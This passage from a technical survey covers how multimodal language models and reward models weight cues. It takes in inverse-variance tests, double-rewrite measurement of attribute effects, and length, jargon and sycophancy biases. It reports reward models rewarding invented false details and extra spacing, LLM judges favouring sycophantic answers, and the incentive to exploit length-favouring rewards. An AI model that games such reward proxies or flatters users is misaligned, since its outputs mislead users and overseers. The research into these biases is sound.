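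This gives two possible standards. One compares the model with the best use of the cues in the data, so it counts poor detection of the signal as excess reliance on the proxy. The other compares the model with the best use of the information it can extract from those cues, which isolates mistakes in weighting. To fix a model, a developer needs to know whether it detects the signal poorly or weights the cues poorly, because better weighting won't help a model that can't detect the bird.

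### Language models against inverse-variance weighting

Ernst and Banks used the second yardstick when they tested sight and touch separately and predicted the weights from the results. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, did the same with nine language models. The models estimated

- the position of a marker on a line,
- the ratio of the lengths of two lines,
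- the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and
- the duration of a conversation from its transcript.

For all but the last, a model received the problem as text, an image or both. The text versions showed the lines as keyboard characters and described the path in words. Ma and colleagues asked for a number without written reasoning, and each model had access to its answers to earlier trials.

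They compared the model's answers to the combined problem with three weighted averages of its separate answers to the text and the image: equal weights, best-fitting weights, and weights proportional to inverse variance. Variance alone can mislead, because a model that answered 0.5 to every image would have zero variance, and its image answers would get all the weight. A second version of the inverse-variance rule avoids this by using the true values. It first corrects each source's systematic errors, then weights the sources by how much error remains and how correlated their errors are.

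GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models and still combined its sources badly. In the path task, its error was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with images, on a scale where 1 is the error from always guessing the middle of the range. If the two errors are independent, the image deserves a weight of only

$$\frac{0.01^2}{0.01^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.0025.$$

When GPT-5 Mini had both sources, the image still affected its answers more than it should have. The model did so much worse with the image than with the text that giving the image even 10% of the weight would more than double the error, from 0.01 to about 0.022. (Ma and colleagues couldn't turn off this model's reasoning, so they set it to the lowest level. The remaining reasoning may explain its near-perfect results with text.) In the line-ratio task, by contrast, many models gave the image less weight after the researchers blurred it.

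When given both sources, Llama-4 Maverick made smaller errors than the inverse-variance combination of its separate answers would have made. This is possible because an ideal observer is optimal only among the strategies its designer considered, and the inverse-variance rule is the best only among linear ways to combine the two answers. A model that has both inputs at once can do more than average two estimates, for instance by using the text to work out what the image shows. Ma and colleagues found that a flexible nonlinear model predicted Llama-4 Maverick's combined answers better than any weighted average did.

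They also calculated a Bayesian Consistency Score, which concerns a different weight, the one a model gives to its prior expectation. People who are unsure of a length tend to guess towards the middle of the lengths they have seen recently, and an ideal observer does the same. Ma and colleagues fitted each model's answers as a weighted average of the true value and a fixed expectation. They then tried five changes that should increase the weight on the expectation, such as blurring the image or supplying a longer history. A model gains a point for each change that raises this weight and loses one for each that lowers it. It gets no point if the expectation already has over 90% of the weight, because the evidence then has almost no effect on its answers. The maximum score over three tasks is 15.

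GPT-5 Mini had the highest total, 11.9, followed by Llama-4 Maverick with 10.9, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.7. GPT-5 Mini could come first despite its trouble with poor images because the score depends only on whether a weight moved in the right direction, and that weight isn't the one that divides text from image.

### Following the text without overweighting it

Later studies tested newer models with questions whose answers are words rather than numbers. Inverse variance doesn't apply directly to words, but the logic of the two-cue example does, because independent evidence adds up in log odds. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four models an image that supported one answer and a passage that supported another. They measured each model's log odds between the two answers with neither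 source ($\pi_0$), with only the text, with only the image, and with both. Subtracting $\pi_0$ from the single-source results gives the evidence from the text ($e_T$) and from the image ($e_V$). They then fitted

$$\text{log odds with both} = \beta_T\, e_T + \beta_V\, e_V + \pi_0.$$

An ideal observer with independent sources has $\beta_T = \beta_V = 1$. Suppose a model has no initial preference, the passage alone moves it to 20 to 1 for the text's answer, and the image alone moves it to 5 to 1 for the image's answer. Given both, it should favour the text's answer 4 to 1. A conflict test would record only that the model chose the text's answer, even though it weighted both sources correctly.

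Barua and colleagues blurred the images and replaced words in the passages to varying degrees. They fitted the weights on cases with at most one damaged source, then used them to predict each model's preferences when both could be damaged. The predictions explained 80–86% of the variance for three models and 69% for Gemma3-4B. A rule that followed the more confident source did much worse, as did one with both weights fixed at 1. The fitted weights worked almost as well when the researchers damaged the inputs in new ways, by blacking out parts of the image and making the passage less relevant.

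The results for Qwen3.5-4B show how far winning a conflict can differ from excess weight:

| Kind of image | Strength of text evidence relative to image | Weight on text relative to image | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents | 1.44 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Photographs | 2.03 | 0.56 | 1.14 |
| Real-world scenes | 2.88 | 0.68 | 1.94 |

The model gave text too little weight relative to images in all three cases. It still tended to follow the text for real-world scenes, because the passages stated their answer outright and the images needed interpretation. Earlier researchers called such behaviour "blind faith in text", but Barua and colleagues attribute much of it to the text being stronger evidence.

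In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) ran a similar analysis on four open models, using 2,000 questions that asserted a wrong answer about a photograph or document. The ratio of text weight to image weight was 1.23 and 1.32 for two LLaVA models, 0.94 for Qwen2-VL and 0.68 for InternVL3. Although Qwen2-VL weighted the two almost equally, it favoured the image's answer by about 1.7 to 1 on average when text and image conflicted, so a clear preference again required little overweighting.

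They also paired questions so that the image showed A and the document gave B in one, and the reverse in the other. In 28% to 41% of the pairs, depending on the model, the model gave the same answer both times, so it was biased toward that answer and followed neither source consistently. An ordinary conflict test, run in one direction, could count this bias as reliance on the text.

All four models had weights below 1 for *both* sources, so they responded less to the combined evidence than to the sum of its parts. This would be a mistake if the sources were independent, but an observer who thinks the two sources share some errors should discount them both.

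It is still unclear whether newer and larger models weight cues better. In the ruler experiment from *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, the models' weights shifted with reliability only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer's. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) tested six open models and found that how they shifted their reliance when one source became worse depended on the task, the kind of evidence and the model. This was still true after adjusting for how much accuracy each source had lost, and GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash behaved similarly.

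These tests take the model's response to each source alone as given. Suppose half the documents in a collection are wrong, but a model that sees only the document gives 20-to-1 odds that it is right. The calculation uses those odds to work out the ideal answer, so a model with perfect weights of 1 and 1 would still rely on the documents far too much. The weights show whether a model combines evidence consistently with its responses to each source alone, but the data are needed to check whether those responses are justified.

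### When the ideal weight is zero

The 40% in the original example also depends on the data, which can change. If the proxy's mean becomes $m y$ once the model is in use, its ideal weight is proportional to $m$ instead of 0.84. The table compares two fixed rules, one with the weights that were ideal in training and one that ignores the proxy.

| Proxy in use | Ideal share for the proxy | Accuracy with 40% on the proxy | Accuracy with 0% |
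|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 40% | 93.7% | 90% |
| Half as strong | 25% | 90.3% | 90% |
| Uninformative | 0% | 85.8% | 90% |
| Reversed | Negative | 72.9% | 90% |

The rule that was ideal in training does better than ignoring the proxy as long as the proxy alone is right on more than about 65% of inputs. The proxy in the third row is spurious as *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* defines the term. Judged against deployment, all of the 40% is excess reliance, even though a model trained to maximise accuracy on its training data should have learned it.

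A designer rarely knows which row will apply. Suppose the proxy has an 18% chance of reversing and otherwise behaves as in training. The two rules then have about the same expected accuracy, 90%, because the 40% rule gains 3.7 points if the proxy holds and loses 17 if it reverses. A proxy share of about 22% does better, with an expected accuracy of 91.2%. As long as a reversal is less than 50% likely, some positive weight on the proxy gives higher expected accuracy than none.

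Doubt about the proxy is therefore a reason to reduce its weight, but setting the weight to zero requires a stronger reason. One is that the designer wants the highest accuracy the model can guarantee whether or not the proxy reverses, in which case the best weight is exactly zero. Another is that the chance of a reversal may depend on the weight itself. Once a reward model scores longer answers higher, people and models have a reason to produce long answers that are no more correct, and the designer can't tell from the training data how often they will do so.

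## How can one measure what a reward model responds to?

In an artificial dataset, a researcher can set each cue to any value. A reward model reads text, and nobody can change an answer's length or politeness without changing its words. The easiest approach is therefore to leave the answers as they are. The researcher labels each answer as having an attribute ($w=1$) or lacking it ($w=0$), scores them all, and subtracts one average from the other:

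$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} r(x_i,a_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} r(x_i,a_i)$$

Here $r(x_i,a_i)$ is the score of answer $a_i$ to prompt $x_i$, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the sizes of the two groups. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this the naive method, because it mixes the effect of the attribute with the effects of everything correlated with it. Suppose a reward model deducts 2 points for sloppy spelling, and sentiment doesn't affect its scores. If 60% of the negative answers and 20% of the positive ones have sloppy spelling, positive answers score 0.8 points higher on average, so the model appears to reward positive sentiment. Collecting more answers with the same proportions of sloppy spelling wouldn't remove this bias.

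Weights inferred from correlations have the same weakness. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) had language-model judges give an overall score and separate ratings for completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across the models being judged, the style rating correlated perfectly with the overall score, and the paper concludes that the judges implicitly favour style. But a model with better style may be better in other ways too. Safety ratings were nearly identical for most models, so they could hardly have correlated with the overall score, however heavily the judges weighted safety.

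### The attribute effect

The *attribute effect* is the average change in score when one attribute of an answer changes and the rest stays fixed. Reber and colleagues define it as an average treatment effect, the quantity that a drug trial estimates. Each answer has a version $a(1)$ with the attribute and a version $a(0)$ without it, identical in every other way:

$$\text{attribute effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,a(1)) - r(x,a(0))\big]$$

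One can take this average over all answers, only over those that already have the attribute, or only over those that lack it, and the results can differ a lot. Suppose worked examples add 2 points to answers on hard questions and 0.5 points to answers on easy ones. If 80% of the answers with examples are about easy questions, and 80% of those without are about hard ones, the average effect is 0.8 points among answers that have examples and 1.7 among answers that lack them. Someone who expects a language model to start adding examples to answers that lack them needs the second average.

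### Rewriting an answer twice

A dataset contains only one version of each answer, but a language model can write another with one attribute changed. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to do this without changing anything else. GPT-4o usually changed the attribute, but it also corrected typos and tidied the formatting. If the researcher compares the rewrite with the original, the measured effect of the attribute includes the effect of those corrections.

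Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite:

1. The language model rewrites the answer to flip the attribute.
2. It rewrites the result to flip the attribute back.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the researcher subtracts the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
4. The researcher averages these differences over all the answers.

If $\mathrm{Re}(a,w)$ is the rewrite of answer $a$ that gives the attribute the value $w$, the difference for one answer is

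$$\delta = \begin{cases} r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(a,0),1)\big) - r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(a,0)\big) & \text{if } w=1,\\[2pt] r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(a,1)\big) - r\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(a,1),0)\big) & \text{if } w=0.\end{cases}$$

The original's score doesn't appear in the formula. Both scores come from text that the language model has already tidied.

Reber and colleagues illustrate this with film reviews and an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. The scores come from FsfairX, an open reward model:

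| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It wsa great to see smoe…" | −7.6 (vowel) | −5.6 (consonant) | −5.6 (vowel) |
| "My girlfriend once brought around…" | −5.2 (consonant) | −5.2 (vowel) | −5.1 (consonant) |

For the misspelt review, the original's score minus the first rewrite's is $-7.6-(-5.6)=-2.0$, which wrongly suggests that FsfairX penalizes vowels. The difference between the two rewrites is $-5.6-(-5.6)=0$. The typos lowered the original's score by 2 points, and the first rewrite had already removed them.

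The proof that this works in general rests on two assumptions. Let $z$ stand for everything about an answer that rewriting leaves alone, such as its topic, and $\xi$ for everything that rewriting may disturb, such as its spelling. The first assumption is that a rewrite replaces $\xi$ with a random draw from the same distribution, whichever way it changes the attribute. The second is that the score is a sum, $r = g(w,z) + h(\xi)$ for a given prompt, so that the reward model penalises a typo equally whether or not the answer has the attribute. If $m$ is the average of $h$ after rewriting, the expected difference between the two rewrites is

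$$\big[g(1,z) + m\big] - \big[g(0,z) + m\big] = g(1,z) - g(0,z),$$

which is the effect of the attribute alone. Individual rewrites may still differ in their errors, but those differences average out.

With a single rewrite, the error is $h(\xi)-m$ for an answer that had the attribute and $m-h(\xi)$ for one that lacked it. If the two groups are the same size, the average error is half the difference between their average values of $h$. The naive method's error from the same features is the whole difference, so a single rewrite removes only half of that error.

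### Tests with a known answer

In the full vowel test, Reber and colleagues varied how many words they misspelt in the reviews that started with a vowel. As they added typos, the naive method and the single rewrite both gave increasingly negative estimates of how an initial vowel affects the reward, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero.

For a second test, they replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a classifier that estimates whether a film review is positive. Its output should depend little on length. They grouped reviews by length and sentiment, then drew samples in which the two were increasingly linked, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. (They give the sample size as 9,374, but the counts they list for each sample add up to about 9,148.) The naive method estimated a strong effect of length, which grew as the link strengthened. Both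 rewriting methods estimated effects near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the link strengthened, while the double-rewrite estimate didn't.

In both tests the right answer is about zero, so a method that shrank every effect towards zero would also pass them. A third test partly addresses this. Reber and colleagues measured the effect of helpfulness on the scores of ArmoRM, another reward model, using 5,148 answers in which they varied the link between helpfulness and complexity. The naive estimate rose as the link strengthened, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed positive and nearly constant. The double-rewrite method therefore doesn't shrink every effect to zero, but nobody knows the true size of the effect in this test.

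### Is length bias real?

When Reber and colleagues applied both methods to leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than the double-rewrite method for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was a revision of FsfairX meant to correct several biases, including length. By the double-rewrite estimate, the revision reduced length bias less than it seemed to, and it may have made the model penalise complexity.

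Other experiments find length effects that the naive method can't explain. Fein and colleagues varied length while holding correctness fixed in tests on school mathematics. For each question they had an incorrect answer averaging 184 words, a correct one averaging 171, and a wordier version of the correct one averaging 477. They measured how often each of five reward models scored each correct answer above the incorrect one. The one older model did no better than chance with the short correct answer but usually scored the long one above the incorrect answer. The two rates differed significantly for all five models, in one direction or the other.

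Their results also support Reber and colleagues' warning about correlations. Skywork-Llama-8B was one of the newer models that penalised wordiness, but its scores had a positive correlation of 0.27 with length on RewardBench 2, a general test set for reward models. The correlation alone would wrongly suggest that the model favoured wordiness.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) gives indirect evidence that some length bias is real. It corrected reward models' scores for their relationship with length, and models whose scores had correlated more with length tended to improve more (the correlation between the two was 0.76 on the harder chat questions of the original RewardBench). If longer answers had scored higher only because they were better, the correction should have made the models worse.

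*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested how three language-model judges respond to padding and to content. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other with no new facts. All three judges preferred the expanded version, with biases of 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. In 25 other pairs, one answer was a copy of the other, cut to about 40% of its length, and the judges preferred the complete one 88% to 100% of the time. They evidently recognised real content but still gave credit for filler. These judges were prompted to compare answers, and a reward model trained on preferences could behave differently.

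Several differences between the studies could explain their conflicting results. They tested different reward models, and Fein and colleagues found that even the sign of the effect varies between models. Opposite effects on different prompts can also average out to nearly zero. And a "longer" response can contain more padding or more information.

The rewrites themselves may explain part of the gap. Reber and colleagues print a random sample of eight answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations, with their ArmoRM scores. The averages are:

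| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four short answers (lengthened, then shortened) | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.134 |
| Four long answers (shortened, then lengthened) | 0.123 | 0.114 | 0.114 |

Across these eight answers, the average length effect is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with a double rewrite. Some of the reduction is a valid correction, since several of the short originals were carelessly written and the first rewrite cleaned them up. But one short original only named "smaller form factors" as an advantage of solid-state drives. The first rewrite added an explanation, and the second, which was meant to shorten the answer again, kept it. If the second rewrite keeps content that the first one added, the two versions differ less than a long and a short answer normally would, and the estimated effect is too small. Likewise, when the first rewrite cuts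 information from a long answer, the second can restore the length without restoring the information.

Eight answers are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest that the double rewrite measures the effect of wordiness with content held roughly constant, while the naive method also includes the effects of other differences between long and short answers. A reward model could therefore show a small effect by the first method and a large one by the second, even if both were calculated correctly.

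### What a rewrite can't separate

Some attributes can't be changed without changing others. One answer in Reber and colleagues' sample of sentiment rewrites described what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do. The negative rewrite changed this to "unable to", which is a different factual claim. ArmoRM scored the original 0.107, the negative rewrite 0.039, and the second rewrite, which made the answer positive again, 0.109. Comparing the two rewrites gives positive sentiment an effect of 0.070, but much of that may be a penalty for a false statement. The error doesn't cancel because it occurs in only one direction, which violates the first assumption.

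Other attributes have no clear meaning for some answers. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative, it described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". It also sometimes answered questions it was supposed to rewrite, until they told it not to. They read the rewrites to check them and acknowledge that judging their quality remains subjective.

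Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) face the same problem in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, where they use rewrites to train reward models. They accept that making an answer clearer may also make it longer. To counter this, they pair both versions of the answer with an unrelated question that neither one answers, and train the model to score them equally.

The second assumption fails when attributes interact. Suppose a reward model gives longer answers an extra point only if their spelling is good. GPT-4o corrects the spelling before the comparison, so the double rewrite shows an effect of one point even if most of the original answers had spelling errors and would have gained nothing from being longer. The estimate then describes answers written in GPT-4o's style.

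Interactions also make it unclear how to divide a difference in score between two attributes. *CoLD* (2025) studies process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. It splits the total effect of changing correctness from $c^*$ to $c$ and length from $\ell^*$ to $\ell$ into two parts:

$$r(c,\ell) - r(c^*,\ell^*) = \underbrace{r(c,\ell) - r(c^*,\ell)}_{\text{correctness}} + \underbrace{r(c^*,\ell) - r(c^*,\ell^*)}_{\text{length}}$$

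The length part here is the effect of length on the score of a step with correctness $c^*$. Suppose extra words raise the score of a wrong step by 1 point and don't change the score of a correct step. The length part is then 1 if $c^*$ is the value for a wrong step and 0 if it is the value for a correct step.

### How many words make up for a mistake?

Even perfect estimates of the effects of length and correctness wouldn't show which one a model relies on more. Reber and colleagues divide each effect by the spread of the scores, which puts all effects in the same units but doesn't account for how much the rewriter changed the answers. The instruction to make an answer longer doesn't specify a number of words, so a rewriter that added twice as many might double the length effect without any change in the reward model.

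A trade-off curve would solve this by asking how much correctness offsets a given added length. Starting from an answer with correctness $c$ and length $\ell$, the curve gives, for each added length $\Delta\ell$, the loss of correctness $\Delta c$ that returns the score to where it began:

$$r(c-\Delta c,\ \ell+\Delta\ell) = r(c,\ell)$$

Each point on the curve is a point of subjective equality. In the earlier example, where a correct step added 0.6 to the score and was worth 600 words, the curve is a straight line. If instead each *doubling* of the length added 0.3, an answer missing a step would have to be four times as long to make up for it. That takes 600 extra words for a 200-word answer and 2,400 for an 800-word answer. An experiment at a single length could not distinguish the two cases.

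To measure such a curve, a researcher could take solutions with a known number of correct steps, introduce errors into one, two or three of them, and pad each version to several lengths. Passing every version through the same rewriter would keep differences in writing style from biasing the comparison. The researcher would still need to define a unit of correctness, since an error in the first step may ruin a solution while an error in the last step leaves most of it usable.

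Nobody seems to have published a curve of this kind for a reward model. Fein and colleagues come close to providing one point on it. For models that penalise wordiness, they measured how often adding about 300 words to a correct answer makes it score below an incorrect one. They note that the trade-off is harder to measure for open-ended questions, whose answers can't be checked mechanically. *RM-Bench* (2024) compares correct and incorrect answers in concise and verbose versions, which gives two levels of each attribute. It also tested Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a reward model that scores correctness and verbosity separately. In mathematics and programming, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so an output labelled "correctness" doesn't necessarily provide the missing scale.

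In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write scoring guides, or rubrics, that lead a language-model judge to the same preferences as a given reward model. Some rubrics listed percentage weights that look like exchange rates, such as 30% for fulfilling the task, 20% for accuracy and 15% for conciseness. Later rubrics matched the reward model better and mostly dropped the weights, leaving the judge to combine the criteria. When the criteria usually agree, matching preferences can't determine the weights, for the same reason that accuracy couldn't distinguish models A and B. Sodhi and colleagues didn't edit answers to check whether the reward model responds to each criterion as the rubric implies.

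### Finding attributes that nobody listed

All these methods require someone to name the attribute first. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models propose attributes and then tested them with rewrites. Their target was Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that Fein and colleagues call Skywork-Llama-8B. For each of 20 topics, they

1. collected answers from several language models and scored them with the reward model,
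2. showed the answers and scores to a language model, which suggested attributes that might explain the high scores,
3. added each attribute to existing answers and recorded the average change in score, along with how often another language model preferred the edited answer,
4. kept the attributes that the reward model liked and the other model disliked, generated variations on them, and repeated the process.

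The search produced 17 candidates in 7 of the topics. Of these candidates, 10 passed the significance tests for both the reward model and the judge on new prompts, with rewrites by three different language models.

The search found one candidate, putting three spaces between words, by accident. A typo in one sampled answer led to tests of spelling errors, which lowered the score by 0.40, then repeated words, which lowered it by 0.76, and then extra spacing, which raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces raised the score by 0.41, but the judge preferred the triple-spaced answer only 3% of the time. Another candidate, an unsourced quotation from an official, led Wang and colleagues to test invented details in general. When users asked about events that never happened, adding plausible false details raised the score by 2.5 points on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap that large corresponds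 to a 93% preference for the answer with the false details.

The search also showed that effects can depend on the topic. The model favoured lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mix of prompts, so an average over that mix would have missed the preference.

Wang and colleagues usually compared an edited answer with the original rather than with a second rewrite, because few originals already had the attribute. Their results may therefore include the error that double rewriting corrects. They told the rewriters not to fix existing mistakes, and they used three rewriters, which guards against unintended changes specific to one model but not against those common to all three. A few attributes were already common in the originals, making them a less reliable baseline. For example, about a third of the answers to conspiracy theorists already praised vigilance as responsible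 scepticism, so adding such praise made less difference than it otherwise would have.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, test each proposed attribute both by adding it and by removing it. Given two answers, their system proposes attributes that might explain why one scored higher. A rewriter then adds the attribute to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. If the rewriter improved every answer it edited, the attribute would pass the first test but fail the second, so using both tests gives some protection against this problem without a second rewrite.

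For FsfairX, 36% of the explanations that GPT-4o wrote passed both tests. When He and colleagues trained a small model on explanations that had passed or failed, 48% of its explanations passed, the highest rate of any system. Edits that moved scores up or down at random would pass both tests up to a quarter of the time, so some of the explanations that pass do so by luck.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, define each attribute more precisely by having a language model write it as a short computer program that returns true or false for any text. The program can then confirm that an edit removed the attribute. They applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. They tested ten attributes that were statistically linked to a label in the training data. Removing the attribute changed the predictions as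 expected for nine of them in BERT but only six in RoBERTa. For reward models, they have completed only the statistical analysis, on the preference data in RewardBench 2. Those results identify proxies that a reward model could learn from such data, but not which ones any particular model uses.

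## When does a reward model's preference count as over-reliance?

An attribute effect measures how much a reward model's score changes when an answer gains a list or loses its jargon, but not how much it should change. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and then a higher score is justified. In the artificial example, we could use an ideal observer to determine how much reliance was justified because we knew exactly how informative each cue was. Nobody knows this for lists, so researchers need another standard. They can ask people to judge the same pairs of answers, or build pairs in which one answer is plainly wrong.

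### Asking people about the same pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used human judgments as the standard for five attributes: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). They used 100 queries for each attribute. The queries for length, structure and jargon were real questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Sycophancy requires a user with an opinion, so they generated queries that expressed one. For vagueness, they used mostly human-written research questions about language processing, which need specific answers. GPT-4o wrote the answers and produced each pair by double rewriting.

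Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice became the standard. Four reward models scored the same pairs, and three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged them. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the model prefers the version of pair $i$ with more of the attribute, and 0 otherwise. Let $h_i$ be the same for the human majority. Then

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|.$$

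*Skew* is how often the model prefers the altered version, and *miscalibration* is how often it disagrees with the human majority. The ideal skew is the same as people's, which need not be 50%. But a model with the ideal skew can still be miscalibrated. If the model and the human majority each prefer the longer answer in 50 of 100 pairs, they could agree on every pair or on none.

On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but their miscalibration for structure was only about 13%, because people usually chose it too. Skew alone would have made this look like a severe bias. For jargon and vagueness, miscalibration exceeded 50%. Reward models preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, and people preferred it 20.9% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, those rates would produce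 disagreement on $0.475 \times 0.791 + 0.525 \times 0.209$, or about 49%, of pairs. The actual disagreement was at least that high, so the reward models' choices about jargon seem unrelated to people's.

The language-model judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it less often than people did, but they still disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs.

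### How firm is the human majority?

Some of this disagreement comes from the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people voting by coin toss would be unanimous a quarter of the time, which gives a rate of 75%, or slightly less if they sometimes declared a tie. The reported rates were 71.9% for length, 74.1% for sycophancy, 77.3% for jargon, 80.7% for structure and 85.7% for vagueness.

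Suppose that in every pair, six people in ten would prefer the shorter answer. A majority vote among three people picks the shorter answer 65% of the time. A reward model that always matched what most people prefer would pick it every time, so its miscalibration would be 35%. For length and sycophancy, much of the measured miscalibration could be noise of this kind.

The votes on vagueness were the most consistent, but the researchers cast them because the questions required specialist knowledge. The researchers had also designed the test and knew what it was meant to detect, so their votes are weaker evidence of what other experts would prefer.

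### Whether models exaggerate their training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the preference dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one of the two answers was structured, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. They then correlated each attribute with preferences on the altered pairs, and the average correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. If an attribute is either present or absent, and the altered answer comes first in half the pairs, these correlations correspond to choosing the altered answer 68% and 44% of the time, respectively. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models may turn slight patterns in the data into strong preferences.

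However, skew measures only which answer scores higher. If two answers are identical except that one uses a list, a reward model that adds 0.01 points for lists has a skew of 100%, and so does one that adds 5 points. If lists won 65.5% of the training comparisons and nothing else distinguishes two answers, the most accurate rule is to choose the list every time, so a skew above 65.5% is not evidence that the model exaggerates the preference in its training data.

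The size of the score gap would be a better test. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 65.5% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.64, and a 54.4% preference to 0.18. A reward model that gave lists 3 extra points would be exaggerating the pattern, at least if lists had no other link to quality in the data.

Jargon was probably linked to preference in the training data, where answers with jargon won slightly more than half of the comparisons. Yet people disliked jargon when little else differed between the answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that an attribute is more noticeable in isolation than when it is mixed with others, as in ordinary answers. A reward model could learn from such data that jargon is a good sign, without exaggerating the link, and still be wrong about jargon on its own.

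### Retraining on altered pairs

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training comparisons in which neither answer had a given attribute. GPT-4o added the attribute to the rejected answer, and the researchers trained the reward model further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs, in some cases with other examples mixed in. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Attribute | Skew | Miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
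|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are statistically clear. The added pairs always penalise the attribute. This is wrong for structure, where the models' skew already matched people's, and for sycophancy, where it was already too low. For length, the skew moved towards people's but the disagreement hardly changed, so the model chose the longer answer less often without choosing it in the right cases.

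### Setting style against correctness

Human votes become unnecessary if one answer is correct and the other isn't. *RM-Bench* contains such pairs for general questions, programming, mathematics and safety. Unit tests check the programs, known solutions check the mathematics, and annotators check the facts in the general answers. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every style of the correct answer with every style of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three groups:

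- *Easy*: the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- *Normal*: both answers have the same style.
- *Hard*: the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style.

Of nearly 40 reward models tested in 2024, the one with the highest average score got only 46.6% of the Hard comparisons right, worse than guessing. That figure is out of date, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 86.5% for a successor of the same size, trained on 26 million curated comparisons, and 93.5% for an experimental version.

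A low Hard score can mean that a model gives style too much weight or that it barely penalizes mistakes. In an example from *RM-Bench*, a reward model scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence false, lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a clause to the false sentence raised it to 4.66. The clause added 0.19 points and the mistake subtracted only 0.01, so a penalty above 0.19 for the mistake would have corrected the ranking without changing how the model treats length.

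The three accuracies are enough for a rough separation of these causes. Suppose the gap between the scores of the correct and the incorrect answer varies normally with a standard deviation of 1. Its average is $c$ when the styles match, $c+b$ when style favours the correct answer and $c-b$ when style favours the incorrect one. Then

$$\text{Easy} = \Phi(c+b), \qquad \text{Normal} = \Phi(c), \qquad \text{Hard} = \Phi(c-b).$$

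The Easy and Hard accuracies determine $c$ and $b$, so the Normal accuracy can be used as a check. For the models below, the predicted Normal accuracy is within four points of the actual one. The last two rows come from *Patterning in Practice*, in which Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on ordinary preference data and then again with different weights on the training comparisons.

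| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness ($c$) | Style ($b$) | $b/c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 2024 (8B) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 1.15 |
| Skywork V2, 2025 (8B) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 1.49 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 (9B), ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.48 | 0.67 | 1.40 |
| Gemma 2 (9B), reweighted training | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.58 |

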